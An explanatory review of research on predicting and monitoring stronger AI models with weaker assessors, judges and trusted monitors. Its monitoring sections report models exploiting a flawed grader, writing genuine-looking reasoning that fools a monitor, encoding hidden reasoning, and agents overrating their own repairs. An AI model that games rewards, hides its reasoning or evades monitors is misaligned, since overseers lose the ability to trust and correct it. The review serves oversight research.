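Later assessors cope better with new tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate about 16,000 questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and on how hard the answer is to guess. If a question needs level 4 in some ability and the target only reaches level 2, the target will probably fail. They trained a simple statistical model on these ratings for each of 15 targets, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For comparison, they trained two other assessors: Llama 3.1 8B on the text of the questions, and another on standard word vectors, which represent word meanings as numbers.

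The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate targets.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the questions | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word vectors | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

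The Llama assessor is the clearest case of a weak model forecasting a strong one, because another language model produced the ratings in the top row, and its ability may have helped. With o1 as the target, Llama's AUROC was 0.85 on familiar tasks, 0.76 on new tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal about where o1 fails, but much of what it learns applies only to the kinds of question it trained on.

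The ratings were also less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail, which leaves an assessor few failures to learn from.

### What the answer adds

Seeing the target's answer helps a judge tell whether that answer is correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether eight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had answered exam questions correctly. The judge was about 7 percentage points more accurate when it saw the option the target chose than when it saw only the question. Seeing the target's full written response raised accuracy further, because the wording also held clues about correctness.

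This small judge did well on much larger models. Its AUROC was 0.85 on Llama3-70B's answers, compared with 0.58 for Llama3-70B's own confidence. On answers from Qwen3-32B, a model absent from the judge's training data, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence.

The judge's probabilities were less accurate on a different set of questions. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, it still ranked answers as well as a judge trained on that dataset, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other judge. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the error to 0.031.

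A judge can get a high AUROC just by learning which questions are hard, without being able to evaluate the answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests for this by comparing different answers to the same question. A judge that ignored the answers would score 0.5, while the paper's small calibrator scored 0.73. It still scored 0.71 when the researchers paired answers with the name of the wrong model, so it was using the answers and not just the model's reputation.

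### Whether a model judges itself better

Models don't seem to have special knowledge of their own abilities that would always put an outside assessor at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to forecast whether each of them would answer an exam question correctly. Without seeing the answers, the two models did about equally well on both targets. When they could see the answers, Qwen judged both targets better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

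However, the forecasts made without answers are weak evidence. Llama forecast its own results with 77.6% accuracy, but it answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been about as accurate. A test with accuracy this close to the baseline could easily miss a small advantage.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such an advantage in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target model, they trained a simple classifier to predict the target's success from its own hidden states after it had read the question, and others to predict it from the hidden states of the other two models. Across all questions, the target's own hidden states gave little or no advantage.

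The three models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of questions, so whether an outside model was likely to answer correctly was usually a good guide to whether the target would. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own hidden states gave better forecasts for factual questions, by about 5%, but not for mathematics. This may be because a model holds some information about whether it can recall a particular fact, while any model can judge the difficulty of a calculation from the question.

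The factual result probably overstates the advantage. On the questions that Ashuach and colleagues selected, any sign that the outside model will succeed is a sign that the target will fail, so information that normally helps the outside classifier hurts it here, but the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics. Either way, a few per cent is a small loss for a weak assessor compared with the loss from moving to a new benchmark.

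### Forecasting an agent's success

Agents are much harder to judge, at least for a model without special training. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the run, at three points during it, and after reading the finished repair. The copies could explore the program's files but not run any code. In one version of the final check, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

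| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC halfway | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too confident, and seeing the finished repair did not help them tell good repairs from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, most differences between the AUROC columns could be due to chance, but none of the scores is good. One repair, which failed, was meant to make a web service return an extra identifier. The ordinary check gave it an 85% chance of working because the one-line change looked sensible. The check that searched for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

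Doubts that arose during a run were no more useful. Claude's average estimated chance of success fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues could almost eliminate GPT's calibration error by rescaling its estimates, but rescaling doesn't improve discrimination because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. Asking several models may not help either. Before the runs, all three models agreed on the likely outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those forecasts were right.

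There was no capability gap in this experiment, since each model judged a copy of itself. A weaker model given the same instructions might do no better. But a very small network can do much better if it has examples of the target succeeding and failing at the same task, as Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, found. Their system works as follows:

1. An existing text model converts each action and each reply from the software into a list of numbers.
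2. A two-layer network, trained on other tasks, combines these into a single point for the whole run.
3. The system averages the points of known successes on the task, and does the same for known failures.
4. It compares the distance from a new run to the two averages.

If a run lies at distance s from the average success and f from the average failure, the estimated chance of success is

e^(−s) / (e^(−s) + e^(−f))

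At distances of 1 and 2, for example, the chance is 73%.

The targets were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini. With about 33 earlier runs of each task, the AUROC for complete runs was 0.93 to 0.95 on customer service, 0.87 to 0.92 on a test of tool use and 0.78 to 0.87 on medical diagnosis. Each comparison is between runs of the same task, so these scores can't come from knowing which tasks are hard. The network could not do any of the tasks itself.

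Some outcomes were predictable well before a run ended. Gill and colleagues let the system stop a run once its confidence in the result reached 90%. It stopped 45% of customer-service runs and predicted 84% of those correctly. On the tool-use test, it stopped 37% of runs and predicted 90% of those correctly. On medical diagnosis, its early forecasts were close to chance, though it stopped fewer runs.

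The skill carried over to new targets. With four known successes and four known failures per task, the average AUROC was about 0.84 for a target missing from the training data and 0.86 for one included in it. The skill did not carry over to new kinds of work. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the trained network did no better than an untrained one. Question assessors have the same weakness, but it matters more here because someone must first run the target many times on the task and grade the results.

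Another method forecasts an agent's overall success rate instead of the result of each run. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that each of 100 open models would give to every action in 500 recorded runs of household tasks in a text-based game. They then estimated each model's success rate from those of models with similar probabilities. These estimates correlated at 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with 0.63 for estimates based on model size. On a set of website tasks, however, size was the better predictor. The method supports the similarity view, since models that favour the same actions tend to succeed equally often, but it requires access to the target's probabilities.

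### What a trusted monitor has to do

Developers might prefer to check a strong model's work with the strongest model available, but if they suspect that model would deceive them, they can't rely on it to report misbehaviour by itself or a copy. They can instead use a trusted monitor, a weaker model that is less likely to be capable of such deception. It flags suspicious work for a person to review or the system to block.

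The monitor sees what the target has done, so it doesn't need to predict it. It can recognise that a program deletes the tests it was supposed to pass, even if it would never have predicted that trick. Its score is therefore the share of misbehaviour it catches at a given rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 108 alarms, of which 8 are real. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that also caught 80% but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would be much less useful.

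When the monitor reads the target's reasoning instead of its output, it again has to predict what that reasoning will lead to. It might read the reasoning to stop an action before it happens, or because the reasoning reveals a motive that the output hides.

### Two sources of monitor error

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate these two parts of the job. The target receives a prompt X, writes reasoning Z and then produces an output O. The monitor sees X and Z and must say whether the output has some property Y, such as cheating on a test. An ideal monitor would know the exact probability of every output that could follow the reasoning, and would classify each output correctly. A real monitor can fall short in both respects:

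- The information gap is the error in its model of the target. It compares π(O | X, Z), the target's real probabilities for each output, with q(O | X, Z), the probabilities the monitor assumes.
- The elicitation error is the error in how it classifies an output. It compares g(Y | X, O), the correct classification, with v(Y | X, O), the monitor's own.

Both are average KL divergences, the measure of distance between probability distributions that also appears in work on distillation. Let ε be the average divergence between the ideal monitor's verdicts and the real monitor's. Then

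|accuracy of ideal monitor − accuracy of real monitor| ≤ √(2ε)

ε ≤ average KL(π ‖ q) + average KL(g ‖ v)

A monitor is less accurate than the ideal one by at most the square root of twice the sum of the two errors. A monitor that understands the target and recognises misbehaviour must therefore be nearly as accurate as the ideal.

The bound is loose in the other direction, since large errors need not do any harm. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the target cheats 90% of the time, while the monitor puts the chance at 60% and recognises cheating perfectly. The information gap is

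0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23

so the bound allows a loss of up to 67 percentage points. The actual loss is zero, because both monitors would say that the target is going to cheat. A weak model can be a poor predictor of its target's exact probabilities and still be a good monitor.

Using the target as its own monitor removes the information gap. The monitor's assumed probabilities q then equal the target's real probabilities π, so the divergence between them is zero and only the elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning in a code was its own best monitor. For ordinary reasoning, they expect elicitation error to be the larger problem, for example when a plausible excuse misleads the monitor.

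The result assumes that the monitor uses the target's probabilities. Asking the target for a verdict may not provide them, because models predict many of their own tendencies poorly. The target may also hide its own misbehavior, which is the reason for using a trusted monitor.

A monitor can become less accurate as its target is trained, even if both started as the same model. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. A copy without this training read the model's reasoning and judged whether the answer would exploit the flaw. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply as the trained model began to write genuine-looking solutions and then give a negative number. Accuracy fell even when the training did not reward the model for fooling the monitor, and fell further when the training did.

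### When the reasoning leaves something out

A monitor cannot read about a cause that the reasoning does not mention. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models on difficult problems, including medical diagnosis. They ran each model with and without a particular detail in the problem, such as the patient's sex. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the right answers.

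A model's written reasoning can omit important influences on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. The researchers examined cases where the model almost never gave the right diagnosis without reasoning. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and another clinical detail at least 24%, yet the reasoning hardly ever mentioned either influence. A monitor could still flag such an influence using the target's behaviour in earlier runs, but that would be prediction, and reading the reasoning more carefully would not replace it.

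### Detection by weaker and stronger judges

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that how much a monitor detects depends on factors including its capability and its resistance to misleading reasoning and to collusion with the target. The table uses Xiao and colleagues' figures for exam answers to compare how well judges of different strengths ranked right answers above wrong ones, although these judges were looking for honest mistakes rather than misbehaviour.

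| Judge | Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Gemma 3 27B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for a probability | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked for a probability | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown five similar graded answers by the target | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar graded answers by the target | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the target's graded answers | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on graded answers by eight models | 0.89 | 0.87 |

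Using a judge four times as large made little difference by itself. The larger judge did better than the smaller one when shown examples of the target's past answers, which the smaller one seemed unable to use. But the smaller judge did best of all after training on thousands of graded answers. For a developer who has such records, training a weak judge may help more than switching to a stronger one. Records of real deception would be much harder to collect, because the developer would first have to detect the deception.

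How well a checker does also depends on the strength of the model it checks. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models checked the answers of 15 models. As the models giving the answers became stronger, the checkers accepted nearly all of the correct answers but caught a smaller share of the wrong ones. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible mistakes. Strong models did so less often, so a checker that relies on such signs finds fewer of them when a strong model is wrong.

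A checker can catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors and still let fewer errors through. If a weak model is wrong 40% of the time and the checker catches 80% of its errors, 8% of its answers are undetected mistakes. If a stronger model is wrong 10% of the time and the checker catches only 30% of its errors, 7% of its answers are undetected mistakes. But the checker's approval is weaker evidence that the stronger model's answer is correct, since the checker also approves most of that model's wrong answers.

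## How accuracy changes as the capability gap grows

The gap between two models can widen because the predictor gets weaker or because the target gets stronger. These changes can have opposite effects on accuracy, though people often discuss them as one. An engineer looking for a small model to speed up a large one needs to know how much accuracy a weaker predictor would lose. The effect of a stronger target matters to a developer who keeps the same trusted monitor while releasing better models.

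### Two ways to widen the gap

Suppose two models answer four-option questions. The predictor is right with probability a and the target with probability t, their errors are independent, and they spread their wrong answers evenly. Then

agreement = a × t + (1 − a)(1 − t) / 3

A predictor that is right 60% of the time agrees with an equally accurate target on about 41% of questions. If the target improves to 90%, agreement rises to about 55%, and at 100% it reaches 60%. If the target instead stays at 60% and the predictor drops to 30%, agreement falls to 27%. The same 30-point gap can therefore produce 55% or 27% agreement, depending on which model changed.

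Agreement rises with the target's accuracy because the predictor picks the right answer far more often than any particular wrong one. When the target switches from a wrong option to the right one, the chance that the predictor matches it rises from 13% to 60%. Once the target is always right, the predictor matches it only by being right, so agreement equals the predictor's own accuracy. Agreement stays at that level even if the target goes on to solve much harder problems, because its answers to these questions no longer change.

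A predictor that shares the target's errors starts from a much higher level and reaches the same end point from above.

| Target's accuracy | Agreement with an unrelated 60% predictor | Agreement with a 60% predictor that began as a copy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41% | 100% |
| 90% | 55% | at most 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

The same improvement in the target therefore raises agreement for one predictor and lowers it for the other.

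None of this holds when a task has no single right answer. Suppose a programming task has two good solutions and the target produces each equally often. A predictor that produces a good solution 60% of the time, split evenly between the two, matches the target 30% of the time. If a stronger target produces five good solutions equally often, including the original two, and the predictor still produces only those two, they match 12% of the time, even though the predictor is as good at the task as before. For essays, programs and search queries, agreement can therefore fall well below the predictor's own success rate.

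### Weaker predictors, same target

In most measurements, weaker predictors do worse. Weaker versions of the chess network Leela matched the strongest version's moves less often, and smaller Qwen models correctly predicted fewer of a larger one's tool calls. Stronger predictors were also better at predicting tool calls in online customer service. In token prediction, Bozorgkhoo and Molybog found that the predictor's perplexity explained more of the variation in acceptance rate than the target's did, and Yan and colleagues found steady gains from adding layers to the predictor.

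Accuracy may level off once the predictor is much stronger than the target. Karvonen and colleagues gave three strong models the same 1,294 claims about how edits to a prompt would change the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B. The chance of rating a true claim above a false one was 0.82 for GPT-5.5, 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are close together and well below 1, which suggests that a lack of general ability doesn't explain the remaining errors. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the target.

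### Stronger targets, same predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers the most target models at different capability levels. The same five predictors, from Qwen3-32B to Gemini 3 Flash, predicted the yes-or-no judgements of 18 models. The table gives the predictors' average accuracy on 11 of those models.

| Target | Without the target's explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% |
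| Qwen3-4B | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% |

Accuracy rises as the targets improve from very small models to medium-sized ones, then levels off. It does not fall even for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are stronger than most of the predictors. The smallest models' explanations were also the most misleading. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 15% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 7% for Qwen3-32B.

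The predictors scored low on Qwen3-0.6B even though its behaviour was simple. It gave almost the same answer to every case in a dataset, so anyone with a record of its answers could have predicted it easily. The predictors had seen only one answer and seem to have expected the model to weigh the facts as they would. Part of the rise in the table may therefore come from better models behaving more as a sensible reader expects. The task also makes prediction easier, because there are only two possible answers and the target has already judged a very similar case.

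In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the larger of two target models less accurately. It had to judge whether a target would have given the same verdict on an online post if the user had not first stated an opinion. The correct answer was yes in half the cases. Opus was right about 78% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. When the user's opinion had changed the target's verdict, Opus missed the change in a third of cases for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. Opus may have treated the larger model as less easily swayed by the user's opinion. On exam questions with a planted hint, its accuracy differed much less, at about 83% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger. The researchers selected the cases separately for each target, so the larger model's cases may have been harder.

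*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest token-level evidence that stronger models are harder to predict. In its experiments, small student models learned to copy the next-token probabilities of teacher models on web text. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With the student held fixed, the KL divergence between student and teacher rose in every case as the teacher improved. Past a certain point, a better teacher also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper attributes this to a gap in learning capacity, which depends on how well each model can learn as well as on its size.

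A rise in KL divergence does not always lower the acceptance rate, because the divergence is very sensitive to cases where the student gives almost no probability to a token the teacher occasionally writes. If a teacher splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the student splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.04 and the acceptance rate is 0.90. If a better teacher splits it 95 to 5 and the student 99.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.15 but the acceptance rate is 0.95. The capability gap also has a weaker effect on measured acceptance. The predictor that An and colleagues tested on three Qwen3 targets had only 6% less text accepted when the target was four times larger.

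### Stronger models are more consistent

A stronger target may be easier to predict for an observer who has already seen some of its responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to many prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

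- **Medicine:** whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on data from a US health survey.
- **A social game:** whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, based on transcripts of games between frontier models.
- **Science:** which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked for a probability, such as the chance that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. A bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of disease is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Other prompts described the same choice using a 20% threshold, or by saying that one mistake was four times as bad as the opposite one, so a consistent model should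 give the same answer to all three versions.

The prediction works as follows:

1. For each prompt, fit a curve that links the model's responses on training cases to a hidden number z between 0 and 1.
2. On a new case, estimate z from some of the model's responses, such as its three answers about likelihood.
3. Use the curves to predict the rest, such as its 13 decisions.

For a yes-or-no decision, the curve is

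ln[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)]

The number β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Take a model that is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2. If β is 1, it says yes 31% of the time when z is 0.1 and 63% of the time when z is 0.3, so knowing z helps only a little to predict the decision. If β is 5, the figures are 2% and 94%, so knowing z makes the decision nearly certain.

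The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Decisions depended only loosely on z in weaker models and came closer to a sharp threshold in stronger ones. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The method scored much lower on less capable models. For the best models, it also worked on types of decision and domains missing from its training data. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses combined.

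The predictor in this study is a short statistical formula that contains no information about kidneys or Werewolf. It can predict a far more capable model because that model has already done the hard part, judging the case. The result doesn't show that a weaker language model could have predicted that judgement. It also depends on the target model reporting its beliefs honestly, and the models in the study had no evident reason to mislead anyone.

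The judgement can also vary between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which reasoning it had written. Responses from one run therefore usually predict that run better than they predict another.

### Whether a strong model can imitate a weak one

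Greater strength alone may not be enough for a model to predict a weaker one accurately. In 2026, an independent researcher tested this in a one-day experiment on multiple-choice mathematics. On the 105 questions GPT-4o had got wrong, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong option 24 times when it answered normally, and 52 times when the prompt told it to consider GPT-4o's likely errors and then answer as GPT-4o.

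This gain overstates how well GPT-5.4 can predict GPT-4o, because it covers only questions that GPT-4o got wrong. A model that chooses wrong options more often will match more of GPT-4o's errors, but it may also miss questions that GPT-4o got right. GPT-5.4 also seemed to imitate a generic weaker model rather than GPT-4o specifically. When the researcher changed only the name of the model to be imitated, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for both names on 197 of the 211 questions that the two named models had answered differently. A Claude Opus model did so on 202 of 209 such questions.

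Written reasoning can also reverse which model is stronger. Claude Haiku 3, a much older model than GPT-5.4, answered 38% of the mathematics questions correctly without written reasoning and 85% with it. GPT-5.4 answered 74% correctly without written reasoning, so it could not have matched all of Haiku 3's correct answers with reasoning by solving the questions without it.

Models have similar trouble imitating people who know less than they do. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compared simulated students with real ones. In one set of exam answers, the weakest third of real students were right 22% of the time and the strongest third 61%. A model told to play each student was right 83% of the time for both groups. In another set, the real figures were 34% and 81%, and the model scored 59% for both. The paper's own simulator, which was trained in how students behave, came much closer to the real students'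 scores, with 15% and 68% on the first set and 42% and 75% on the second.

The difference was also clear in tutoring conversations. At points where a real student had made a mistake, the models that relied on prompts alone gave an error-free reply 82% to 93% of the time. Even a strong predictor that knows the right answer needs information about the particular target to predict whether the target will make a mistake, and which one.

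### What distorts the curves

Within one model family, a predictor's similarity to the target changes along with its strength. Qwen3-1.7B predicts Qwen3-4B better than Qwen3-0.6B does, but it may also be more similar to the target. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy and shared characteristics such as the developer explained 34% to 62% of the variation in how often models made the same errors, depending on the dataset. In the survey by Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, as targets grew, the same small OPT model became worse at predicting Qwen models but better at predicting OPT models. A fair comparison would need several families at every level of strength, because using a different family at each level would still mix the effects of similarity and strength. A newer predictor's training data may also include text written by the target, which could improve its predictions for reasons unrelated to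 ability.

Longer reasoning changes how predictable the target is. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on most tasks and divided the models' errors into a consistent part, such as giving the same wrong answer every time, and an inconsistent part, such as giving answers that vary from run to run. A predictor can learn a consistent error, but if a target's answers are spread evenly over three wrong options, the best single guess is right only a third of the time.

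For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, the inconsistent share of the error was larger on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but more of their error was inconsistent. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced the inconsistent share, so these results don't show that letting a model reason for longer makes it erratic. Runs may instead become long because the model is unsure.

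As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A larger model can still be more predictable overall because it makes fewer errors. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.50, of which 40% is inconsistent, and a large one has an error of 0.20, of which 70% is inconsistent. The inconsistent error falls from 0.20 to 0.14, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes cannot be predicted. The lower inconsistent error would help an engineer who wants a high average match, but it would not help an overseer anticipate the remaining mistakes.

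A curve can also look flat because the tasks have become too easy. Once all the targets answer every question correctly, a predictor's agreement with each target equals the predictor's own accuracy, even if the targets differ greatly on harder work. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that the way newer models solve easy tasks can still be used to estimate how well they will do on harder ones. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions, including the reasoning and tool calls, using models from the previous half-year as reference points. Across science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, the average squared error of these estimates was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average reference model.

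But the method was unreliable for earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A curve measured on one generation of models can therefore fail on the next if the new models work differently.

The measured pairs of predictor and target are well behind the frontier. The ladder of 18 targets ends with models from late 2025, about a year older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest public models of December 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra is more recent, but its predictor was a formula, not a language model. In several other tests, the predictor was stronger than the target, as when Opus 4.8 predicted Qwen models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a gap is unrealistic for a frontier model, because only a model of roughly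 equal ability could investigate it.

No published study appears to have systematically varied the capability gap between predictors and frontier agents, either by testing predictors with a range of strengths on one agent or by testing one predictor on successive generations of agents. In the closest experiments, only a few predictors were used to predict the actions of GPT-5.4 and of small Qwen agents, and the ranking of those that predicted GPT-5.4 varied by task.
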